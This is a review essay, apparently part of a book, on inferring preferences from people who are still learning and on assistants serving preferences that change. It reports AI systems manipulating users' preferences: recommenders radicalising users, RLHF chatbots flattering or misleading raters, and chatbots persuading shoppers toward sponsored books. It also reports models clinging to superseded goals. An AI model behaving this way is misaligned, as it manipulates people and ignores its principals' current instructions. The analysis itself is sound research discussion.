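Giles and Chan illustrate this with a person who chooses between two actions. Action A normally produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε each action produces the other fruit. The analyst wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

Suppose ε is 0.5, so both actions produce either fruit equally often. A person who knows this has no reason to favour one action and will choose each half the time whichever fruit they prefer, so even a million choices would not show which one that is.

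A person's choices reveal something about their preferences even while they are still learning what each action does. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and β is 2. The person expects 0 from an untried action, and expects a tried action to give what it gave last time. They choose A and get a banana. A banana-lover now expects 1 from A and 0 from B, so repeats A with probability σ(2) = 0.88. An apple-lover expects −1 from A and repeats it with probability 0.12. If the person repeats A, the odds that they prefer bananas rise by a factor of 7.4.

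Suppose A produces an apple this time and the person switches to B. A banana-lover would do that with probability 0.88 and an apple-lover with probability 0.12, so the odds that the person prefers bananas rise to about 55 to 1. An analyst who recorded only the actions A, A, B would think the person was undecided. The order of events also matters here, unlike in a pooled estimate.

When the actions control the fruit, an informed person reveals more than a learner. With ε = 0, a single choice by someone who knows how the actions work shifts the odds by a factor of 55. The learner's first choice is always uninformative, and the second shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4 whatever ε is. Over two choices, the learner reveals more than the informed person once the wrong fruit arrives more than about a third of the time.

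### Simulating a learner for every candidate reward

To apply this idea to longer tasks, Giles and Chan keep one simulated learner for each reward the person might have. All of them start with the same beliefs. For each new trajectory, the analyst:

1. calculates how likely each simulated learner was to produce it;
2. multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by that figure, then rescales the results to add up to 1;
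3. works out what the trajectory would have been worth under each candidate reward, and updates the matching learner's beliefs.

The analyst can work from what happened, such as which fruit appeared, without seeing the person's rewards, because each candidate reward function assigns a value to that outcome.

The main test was a slippery 5 × 5 grid with a hole and two goal cells. Each goal could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 candidate rewards. A learner could reveal more about its reward than a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator that already knew the grid when β was 2, but the fixed demonstrator revealed more when β was 10. The learners also tended to reveal more as the grid became more slippery. Giles and Chan suspect this is because the learners took longer to settle and changed their behaviour more often on the way.

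In a set of small random problems, each trajectory from a learner carried less information than one from a fixed demonstrator, but 200 learner trajectories together carried more than 200 from the demonstrator. The learner's total usually became the larger one within the first 30 trajectories. A practised demonstrator repeatedly shows the best behaviour, while a learner reacts to many different experiences.

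Giles and Chan also measured the effect of using the wrong model. Before seeing any data, the analyst gave the true reward a probability of 4 per cent (1 in 25). After 181 trajectories from a learner modelled as fixed, that probability was still only slightly above 4 per cent. Modelling a fixed demonstrator as a learner did about as badly. So, at least in this grid, assuming that a demonstrator is learning is no safer a default than assuming that they are fixed.

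Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less damage than treating the learner as fixed, except in the worst mismatches, which did as badly. Giles and Chan varied a number λ (unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF). A learner with λ = 0 judges an action by its immediate reward plus whatever it currently expects to follow, while one with λ = 1 uses the total reward that actually followed. When the true value was 0.5, an analyst who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent. That is five times the starting probability, but it can still leave most of the probability on wrong answers.

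All the demonstrators in these experiments were computer programs. Giles and Chan used programs because nobody knows a real person's true reward or learning rule, so they could not have checked the inference. The programs learned by textbook rules, the analyst always knew β, and λ was the only part of the learning rule that the analyst ever got wrong. Giles and Chan leave it to later experiments to test whether people learn in a similar enough way.

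### What the learner expected beforehand

Giles and Chan built four rewards that produce identical behaviour in a fixed demonstrator, who already knows the task, so no amount of data from that demonstrator can show which reward is the true one. In their experiment, the probability of the true reward stayed at 25 per cent with the fixed demonstrator but rose to nearly 100 per cent over 500 trajectories from a learner with β = 5.

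The fruit example shows how choices made while learning can reveal preferences that later choices do not. Suppose one person values an apple at 3 and a banana at 1, and another values them at 1 and −1. Both prefer apples by 2, so they behave alike once they know how the actions work. But if each tries action A for the first time and gets a banana, the first person is pleased and repeats A with probability 0.88, while the second is disappointed and repeats it with probability 0.12.

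Those figures assume that both people expect 0 from the untried action. If the first person had expected 2 from anything untried, a banana worth 1 would have been disappointing, and they too would have repeated A only 12 per cent of the time. The analyst could not tell this optimist from the person with lower rewards. Giles and Chan's learners all start with expectations of zero, and their analyst knows this. With a real person, the analyst has to guess the starting expectations, and the extra information is only as reliable as that guess.

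### Helping a learner who might give up too soon

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), which is slightly older than Giles and Chan's paper, studied a person who repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing how good each is. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, and each option is an arm to pull.) A robot receives the person's request and may carry out a different option. The person sees the result, but the robot sees only the requests.

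A robot can easily help a person who already knows what they want but makes random mistakes. If it does whatever the person has requested most often, its expected number of mistakes stays limited however long the task lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that with the same strategy, the robot may keep making mistakes indefinitely when the person is still learning what they want.

Suppose a driver knows that the old road gives a good trip half the time, and has never tried a new road that gives one 70 per cent of the time. The driver tries the new road once and has a bad trip, which happens with probability 0.3. If they always go by their average so far, they now rate the new road at zero and stop asking for it. A navigation system that follows the driver's most frequent request can then keep choosing the old road for good. An analyst watching the requests would conclude that the driver prefers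 the old road, and more data would only strengthen that conclusion. Because one bad trip affects all the later choices, mistakes of this kind are not random noise around the driver's preference.

In the paper's solution, the robot occasionally tries every option, doing so less often over time, and otherwise follows the most frequent request. The driver will eventually have enough experience of each road to ask for the right one, if they request the road with the best record so far more often than any other.

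Chan and colleagues also found that a poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Suppose a driver keeps to the same road after a good trip and changes after a bad one, a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". If one road is good 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, this driver takes the better road on only three trips in four, and never improves. Alone, they have good trips 70 per cent of the time, instead of the 80 per cent they would get by always taking the better road. But the system can work out from each request exactly how the last trip went. It can therefore keep its own score for both roads, choose between them as well as if it had observed the outcomes directly, and match the best performance possible on the problem. The result holds only if outcomes are simply good or bad and the driver never departs from the rule.

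### Working backwards from improvement

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, dealt with longer tasks, in which an observer watches somebody practise and tries to recover the reward behind the improvement. Suppose the learner behaves according to policy π₁, works out how good each action would be if they carried on that way afterwards, and then adopts a new policy π₂ by applying the Boltzmann rule to those values. A reward that explains the step is

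r(s, a) = (1/β) × (log π₂(a|s) + γ E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))]).

KL measures how far apart two sets of choice probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the usual interpretation of Boltzmann choices. The second corrects for the learner having valued future outcomes as if their old habits would continue. A single improvement is therefore enough to identify the reward, except for shifts between states that do not affect the best behaviour.

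In one test, set in a small grid, the observer knew both of the learner's policies exactly. The learner had improved from a score of −19.7 to 0.72, and an agent trained on the recovered reward reached 5.68, the best possible score. In other tests, the observer saw only samples of behaviour, from learners that used four different methods. Agents trained on the recovered reward beat the learner's own best score in three cases and scored slightly below it in the fourth.

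The results varied more on simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed performance and 1 its last, agents trained on the recovered reward scored between 1.4 and 1.54 on three robots. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, they scored −0.99, worse than the learner's starting point. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early in training that the method recovered a reward for lying on the ground. A human beginner's repeated mistakes could mislead an observer in the same way.

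The method assumes that each policy is better than the one before. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes and can get worse for a while. They assume only that the learner moves in a direction that ought to raise the reward. If w_t are the numbers that describe the learner's policy, then

w_{t+1} = w_t + α_t G_t θ,

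where α_t is the size of the step and G_t says how changing each part of the policy would change the outcome features, such as minutes and dangerous junctions. The analyst estimates w_t from behaviour at each stage and picks the θ that best explains the steps.

As with β earlier, the predicted steps depend only on a product, here that of θ and each α_t. Doubling θ and halving every α_t leaves the steps unchanged, so somebody who cares a lot and learns slowly looks the same as somebody who cares less and learns quickly. Ramponi and colleagues rescale the weights before comparing them, so their grid results concern trade-offs, not strength of feeling. Their method recovered those trade-offs from all four kinds of simulated learner, including ones that did not learn by this rule. It also found a useful reward for the hopper. However, they had supplied it with suitable features, such as the distance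 moved, while Jacq and colleagues' method had to find its own.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, removed the need to choose features. They grouped neighbouring attempts into bundles of 15 and treated each bundle as if one policy had produced it. As with a sliding window, a larger bundle reduces noise but mixes more stages of learning. On a 7 × 7 grid, their method recovered a reward that led to the best route, and the rough shape of the reward was visible after 750 of the learner's 5,000 attempts. That is quick for a program, but few people would repeat a task 750 times for an observer. The method also assumes that the analyst knows the learner's step size.

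### Two kinds of learner and three kinds of error

Each of these methods depends on a specific learning rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a much weaker assumption, that the person gets better in the long run, and ask what an analyst can guarantee from it. The person sees the reward of each choice, while the analyst sees only the choices and must re-estimate the reward at every step.

The paper considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most f(T) after T choices, where f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, the learner loses at most 10 over 100 choices and at most 100 over 10,000, so the limit on its average loss per choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A Boltzmann learner's estimate of the reward approaches the truth, and it chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a constant β. It keeps making mistakes even with perfect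 knowledge of the reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the analyst's error in three ways: how much someone would lose by choosing the option the estimate ranks first, how far the estimate's predicted choice probabilities are from those implied by the true reward, and how wrong the estimate is about the value of any single option. A guarantee here means the average error per step shrinks towards zero.

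| Error in | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| Choice probabilities | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The guarantee for the best option has a simple proof. At each step, the analyst predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the learner did last time and 0 for everything else. Acting on that estimate means copying the learner one step late, so the analyst loses what the learner lost, plus at most 1 for the first guess, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total is at most 1 + f(T). When the person faces several situations, copying the last action in each gives a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of situations. The paper says that the same proof covers this case but does not write it out. This extension is less obvious, because copying a driver's last turn at one junction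 affects which junctions come next.

This tells the analyst what the person does, but little about why. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that nothing better is possible in general, using the example of a learner who picks the same option at every step. Suppose a driver takes the safe road every day. The safe road may be worth 1 and the fast road 0, or both may be worth 0.5, which gives the driver no reason to switch. The driver behaves identically and has zero regret in both cases, so any estimate, however many trips it uses, must be off by at least 0.25 for at least one road in one of the cases.

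This is enough for a route planner until the safe road closes. If there are three roads and the driver has only ever used one, the planner cannot tell from the record which of the other two to take. The proof relies on a driver who happened to choose the best road first and never tried another. A no-regret learner can behave this way, but many learners try the alternatives, and Giles and Chan's simulations show how much those trials can reveal. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every no-regret learner, but it does not show that learners' preferences are usually impossible to infer.

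### Averaging over a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner keeps trying everything, because every option always has some chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analyst counts how often the person has chosen each option and converts the shares into rewards by reversing the Boltzmann formula:

R_t(a) = (1/β) × (log p_t(a) − the average of log p_t over all options),

where p_t(a) is the share of earlier choices that went to option a. With β = 1, a driver who took the safe road on 70 of 100 trips has an estimated gap of log(70/30) = 0.85. The formula fixes only differences between options, since adding the same amount to every reward would not change the choices.

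The ordinary pooled estimate eventually works because the learner's early confusion makes up less and less of the record. Suppose a driver's true reward gap is 1, but on trip t they believe it is 1 − 1/√t. The pooled estimate will be about 0.62 after 20 trips and 0.94 after 1,000.

The formal guarantee is much looser. For a learner like this one, the error in each road's value after 1,000 choices is at most about 1.2 with 95 per cent confidence, and that limit is larger than the whole gap between the roads. The limit falls to 0.14 only after 100,000 choices. It doubles if the probability of the rarest option halves, and it applies only after the person has tried everything once. In tasks with many situations, the guarantee gives less weight to the ones the person seldom meets. In every case, the analyst has to know β.

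The theorem describes the long run and assumes that the learner's estimates approach the truth, so it need not conflict with the gridworld result, where an analyst who treated the learner as fixed had inferred almost nothing after 181 trajectories. Giles and Chan's learners may not have met that assumption, because a learner that explores too little may never find out what parts of the grid are worth. Their analyst also had to treat every early mistake as the choice of someone who already knew the grid, which can make the true reward seem much less likely.

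The guarantees about choice probabilities and the best option remain conjectures for the Boltzmann learner. With a single repeated decision, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the total error in choice probabilities grows no faster than β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of options. They propose a similar limit for tasks with several situations. In the single-decision case, a weaker version already follows from the averaging result. If an estimate is within e of the true value for every option, then choosing the option with the highest estimated value loses at most 2e, and the predicted choice probabilities must also be close to the true ones. The conjecture would add a limit that does not get worse when some option is rare.

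The paper also claims that if the error in choice probabilities is at most f(T), the error for the best option has a limit of the same order. Its proof supports only a limit of √(T × f(T)), which is weaker but still grows more slowly than T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the same choice can turn out differently each time, as a drive to the shop can.

### When nobody knows how the person learns

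An objection to all these methods is that a person's learning rule is unknown. The rule is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, so it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Ramponi and colleagues defend their choice of rule by citing evidence that human learning resembles the gradual adjustment in their model, but this broad resemblance does not determine a particular driver's step size or starting expectations.

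The analyst can at least check whether learning explains the change in behaviour. If drivers move to the safe road because of what they have found out, the move should tend to follow delays or near misses on the fast road, and drivers who had smooth trips should move less. A change of taste need not follow either pattern. The analyst can also give some drivers accurate journey times and accident figures at the start. If these drivers behave from the first trip as the others do by the afternoon, the others were probably learning about the roads.

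For future work, Giles and Chan suggest treating the learning rule as another unknown. The analyst would run the simulated learners under several rules and compare how well each rule fits the data. The tolerance for a wrong λ suggests that the list need not contain exactly the right rule. But each added rule has its own step sizes and starting beliefs, and one afternoon of choices may not be enough data to tell the possibilities apart.

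Labelling poses a more basic difficulty, because a person who compares two chatbot answers usually gets no outcome from the choice. They may understand the instructions better after twenty examples, but the record contains no good or bad results that the analyst could use to update a simulated learner.

### Letting people practise first

The practical alternative is to let people learn before the analyst starts using their data. Giles and Chan found support for this in simulations and describe it as common in studies that collect demonstrations. Researchers who study learners do something similar. In their robot experiments, Jacq and colleagues and Ramponi and colleagues both left out at least the first several updates of the learner's training, which Ramponi and colleagues describe as too noisy.

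Practice trips can be used without knowing the learning rule, but how much they help depends on how fast people learn. For the driver above, whose error on trip t is 1/√t, ten practice trips before the twenty recorded ones would raise the average estimate of the gap from 0.62 to 0.77, where the true value is 1. For a driver whose error starts at the same level but shrinks by 20 per cent on each trip, the same practice would raise the estimate from 0.74 to 0.97. Measured practice curves suggest that individuals' learning is often closer to the second driver's, but people differ in speed.

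What people do while they practise also matters. A driver left alone may have one bad trip on the new road, go back to the old one, and look settled by the time recording begins. Stable choices show that learning has stopped, possibly too early. The researcher can prevent much of this by having everyone try every option several times. In the earlier example, the new road gives a good trip 70 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. After a single try, 30 per cent of drivers will have the wrong impression of the new road, compared with 16 per cent after five tries and 5 per cent after fifteen.

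Discarding the practice data loses evidence about the person's preferences. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar circuit, whose early laps include dangerous situations that an expert would never get into. The driver's reactions show what they want to avoid, which may not be clear from a hundred clean laps later. The practice period is therefore worth recording even if the main estimate leaves it out. The analyst can fit a learning model to it separately and check whether the two estimates agree.

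Labellers don't find out whether their answers are right during the real task, but they can during practice. A short set of examples with known answers, each followed by an explanation, can teach them what the instructions mean and let the researcher see when they have understood. This is suitable for rules, such as what counts as a factual error. It is riskier for matters of taste, where labellers may still be discovering or forming their preferences, because feedback on the "right" answer would then teach them the researcher's preferences.

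## Which preferences should an assistant serve if they change while it helps?

An analyst who knew θ_t perfectly at every moment would still have to decide which of its values to act on. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. What she wanted is clear both times, so more data about her tastes would not settle which wish the assistant should follow.

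The assistant may also have helped cause the change. If it spent the weeks between Alice's two requests soothing her worries about her health, it is partly responsible for the second request.

### A reward function for each state of mind

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). This has a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each set of preferences the person could have. The dynamics give the probability of the next state and the next preferences together:

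P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

Here a_t is the assistant's action, so the assistant can change what the person wants. In this model, θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

Any θ can be used to score any step, including steps taken while the person had a different θ. If one plan is best according to every θ the person could come to have, the assistant can follow it. If there is no such plan, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to choose a rule for scoring plans.

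### Two trips scored in eight ways

Suppose a navigation assistant is planning two trips for the van driver. Under option A it says nothing, and the driver takes the safe road on both trips, each worth 1. Under option B it spends the first trip praising the fast road, which makes that trip worth 0. By the second trip the driver no longer minds dangerous junctions and takes the fast road. That trip is worth 3 to the changed driver but 0 to the original one. The driver values everything else the same before and after the change.

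Scoring each trip by the driver's preferences at the time gives 0 + 3 = 3 for B and 1 + 1 = 2 for A. Scoring both trips by the original preferences gives 0 for B and 2 for A. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, which they call objectives.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | B (3 to 2) |
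| Final reward | Every step by the preferences at the end | B (3 to 2) |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences at the start | A (2 to 0) |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | A (2 to 0) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but excluding plans that alter how preferences would have developed | A (B is excluded) |
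| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current preferences | A (1 to 0) |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Excludes plans that any possible version of the person rates below inaction, then picks one that cannot be improved for one version without hurting another | A (B is excluded) |

All eight objectives can go wrong. Real-time reward gives an assistant a reason to make people easier to please. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10, but after one exposure he believes them and scores each further exposure at 100. Over two steps, showing him the theories totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the system maximises real-time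 reward by making Bob a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

Final reward justifies influencing Bob even in a single step, because once he becomes a believer, he approves of having been converted. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective. People judge a chatbot's answers after reading them, so the chatbot can score well by flattering or misleading them.

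Serving the initial reward would protect Bob, but it can also lock people into preferences they would have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learned its reward while a user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it would keep encouraging those patterns. Serving the initial reward can even cause preferences to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every step at −10.

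Natural shifts reward has the same problem in Derek's case, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. An assistant using it also wouldn't aim to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. In the two-trip example, the assistant would choose B if the driver had more than a two-thirds chance of losing the fear of junctions anyway. Constrained real-time reward is so cautious that it permits only inaction in most of the paper's examples.

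Myopic reward leaves out delayed harm, so an assistant that maximises it favours clickbait that wins a click now and loses the user's trust later. The assistant would also choose B if the driver enjoyed the praise enough to make the first trip worth 2. Privileged reward requires somebody to decide which preferences are correct, and choosing Derek's ambition would still make him miserable. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") guarantees that no version of the person does worse than under inaction, but one version's objection can rule out any plan, and in Bob's case only inaction is left.

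### The same numbers can call for different answers

Carroll and colleagues then give an example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges at 100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and a rule that uses only the numbers cannot do both.

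One reply is that the numbers leave out what Bob and Diana think about being changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that letting people score changes in their own preferences could help, but doubt that designers could elicit everything that matters. Diana's answer may also depend on when she gives it, since she may welcome a trainer's nudges after a run but resent them on the sofa.

### Changes that the assistant caused

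The tracking methods described earlier treat drift as random steps that would happen whatever the assistant did. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), a study of recommender systems, adds a term for the system's own influence. With θ for preferences, its update rule is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + k f(θ_t, a_t) + ε_t,

where a_t is the item shown, f is the direction in which the item pushes the person, k is the strength of the push and ε_t is random drift.

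Suppose the assistant recommends the fast road on 50 trips, and each recommendation lowers the driver's penalty for a dangerous junction by 0.01, from 1 to 0.5. A tracker could follow the fall accurately, but its model would treat the change as the driver's own. The assistant would then recommend the fast road more confidently and push the penalty down further. The records would look the same if the penalty had fallen by 0.01 per trip because the driver was getting used to dangerous junctions. As long as the assistant makes the same recommendation every time, the data identify only the sum of the recommendations' effect and the driver's own change.

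*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) points out that recommending an item to learn what a person likes can change what they like. In its model, a system can do almost as well as possible for one user by finding which side of a dividing line their initial tastes fall on, then repeatedly recommending any item on that side. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the system found what they originally wanted. The paper also describes how to choose a mix of items that leaves preferences roughly unchanged, but the system must know the user's initial preferences and have a varied enough catalogue.

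To separate the assistant's influence from other drift, an analyst needs to know what similar people do when the assistant behaves differently. Suppose drivers are randomly assigned to travel with or without the assistant, and the share choosing the fast road rises from 27 to 50 per cent with it and from 27 to 35 per cent without it. The assistant then accounts for 15 points of the 23-point rise. Random assignment matters because drivers who choose to use an assistant may already be in more of a hurry.

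If every participant must have an assistant, researchers can vary how strongly it shows a particular behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user and tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions.

Without an experiment, the analyst has to predict what people would have wanted under a different system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trained one network to estimate simulated users' initial preferences and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The estimates of initial preferences were nearly as good as an ideal method's. Predicting preferences under the different recommender was harder, partly because that recommender was not in the training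 data.

Even a randomised comparison does not show whether the assistant changed the drivers' values or their beliefs. If the assistant had truthfully told them about new traffic lights on the fast road, the same 15-point difference could appear.

### How much one conversation can change

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they preferred to discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or another participant, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

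The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had chosen AI before the chat. The AI group therefore hardly changed, while the human group moved about 17 points away from AI, so the difference between them afterwards does not show that the AI won many people over. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently. The experiment also had no group without a conversation, so it measures the effect of one partner relative to the other, while Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to inaction.

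Some of the change probably came from learning. People who chatted with an AI thought more highly of its emotional support afterward, whichever partner they had wanted. Those who had asked for a human and got one received less support than they expected. As in the choice surveys, it is hard to tell whether these people changed their preferences or discovered them. Shi and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade, and that some people may have asked for the partner they didn't want, hoping to be given the other one.

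They therefore also ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Because everyone in the trial used the chatbot, the results allow comparisons between types of conversation but not with people who didn't use it.

A shopping experiment gives a clearer measure of influence over a single choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an eBook using a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers internally labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so without any influence people would choose one about 20 per cent of the time. When the search engine placed these books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade people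 to choose them, 61.2 per cent did. With a warning and the books marked as sponsored, the figure was 55.5 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and they made this choice again after learning which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. Asking again after disclosure is a sensible way to test whether people endorse an influenced choice, but the evidence here is weak because around two-thirds of people preferred the dollar from the start, and the figures include people who had not chosen a sponsored book. The 5-point fall also means that roughly one in seven of those who first kept their book changed their minds.

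### When people change their instructions

Most changes of mind during a conversation are easier to handle than Alice's. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe three kinds. A user looking for a restaurant may reveal a fact that was true all along, such as being vegan, which changes only what the assistant knows. They may also change what they want, either by revising a detail, such as the city, or by switching to a new task, such as booking a table.

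The researchers turned standard test problems into seven-turn conversations with two changes of each kind. Each conversation ended with the original problem, so they could use the original answer key. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent on mathematics and from 80 to 71 per cent on database queries. Results on 50 software problems varied much more. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86 to 84 per cent, but three models dropped to zero. Tack and colleagues found that several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their permitted tool calls, so these zeros do not measure only a failure to understand the user.

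A model might do worse in a long conversation even if the user never changes their mind. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this with a control that had the same number of turns but no changes. The average score was 0.778 when the user gave the final request in one message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when requests changed, so conversation length explained little of the drop in score. Eight models completely solved 58 to 64 per cent of tasks when the request came in one message, and 18 to 26 per cent in the conversations with the most abandoned requests.

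Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping an explicit list of what the user currently wanted, and deleting withdrawn requests and any conclusions based on them. This raised one model's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying the correct list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a request made in a single message. The earlier conversation can therefore interfere with an assistant's answer even when it has a correct record of the user's current wishes. A language model played the user in these tests, so real users' changes of mind may be easier or harder to follow.

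How models rank also depends on the measure of success. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, simulated customers who changed goals while talking to older models. To count as recovering from a change, a model only had to acknowledge the new goal and not transfer the customer to a human. In new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 per cent of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6. On overall task success, Claude did better than GPT-4o, at 69.9 against 59.5 per cent.

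An assistant may also keep pursuing an old goal because its earlier actions served that goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models spent 15 steps trying to maximise profit before their standing instructions changed to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched immediately.

All four tests treat the latest goal as the correct one, so they measure whether an assistant can follow a change without addressing whether it should. Treating the latest goal as correct is reasonable for restaurants and airline bookings, but an assistant that kept to Alice's original instruction would fail by this standard.

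### Present wishes, earlier instructions or both

Following people's present wishes is usually right for ordinary requests, because the results affect them and they often know things about their situation that the assistant does not. Over a longer period, this approach is a form of dynamic alignment, in which an assistant's goals change along with people's preferences. However, an assistant judged by present wishes can do better by changing those wishes. Designers could try to discount any wishes the assistant caused, but the comparisons described above give only an average effect, such as 15 drivers in every 100, and cannot identify the drivers whose preferences the assistant changed.

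Under static alignment, the assistant serves the goals a person had at an earlier time. This is easiest to defend when the person asked for it, as Alice did because she expected to be tempted. It protects such plans from a moment of weakness, and it gives the assistant no direct reason to make people easier to please. But most instructions are not requests to be held to a plan. A driver who says "avoid dangerous junctions" in March has not asked the assistant to ignore a change of mind in June, and ignoring it would deny the driver the chance to learn.

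Requiring several versions of the person to agree prevents their preferences at any one moment from deciding everything. In the two-trip example, the assistant could not change the driver's preferences by praising the fast road, but it could mention a third road worth 2 to both the original and the changed driver. It is difficult to decide which possible versions should count. Including more of them protects the person better but leaves the assistant fewer ways to help.

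*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the assistant's influence on preferences instead. It compares a person's preferences when using the assistant with those they would have under a baseline policy, then caps the size of any single shift and the total over time. Small improvements could go ahead without approval from every version of the person. But the limits depend on the choice of baseline, and an unwelcome change could stay within them.

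The assistant can also ask again, which is easy when little is at stake or the choice is reversible. Timing matters, because a driver who has already lost the fear of junctions will probably approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to relearning preferences at regular intervals, since someone the system has influenced may ask for more of the same. It would be better for the assistant to ask before trying to persuade the driver, and again afterwards with a full account of what it did. If the driver agrees both times, there is little reason to object. If the driver refuses beforehand, the assistant should not go ahead in the hope of approval later.
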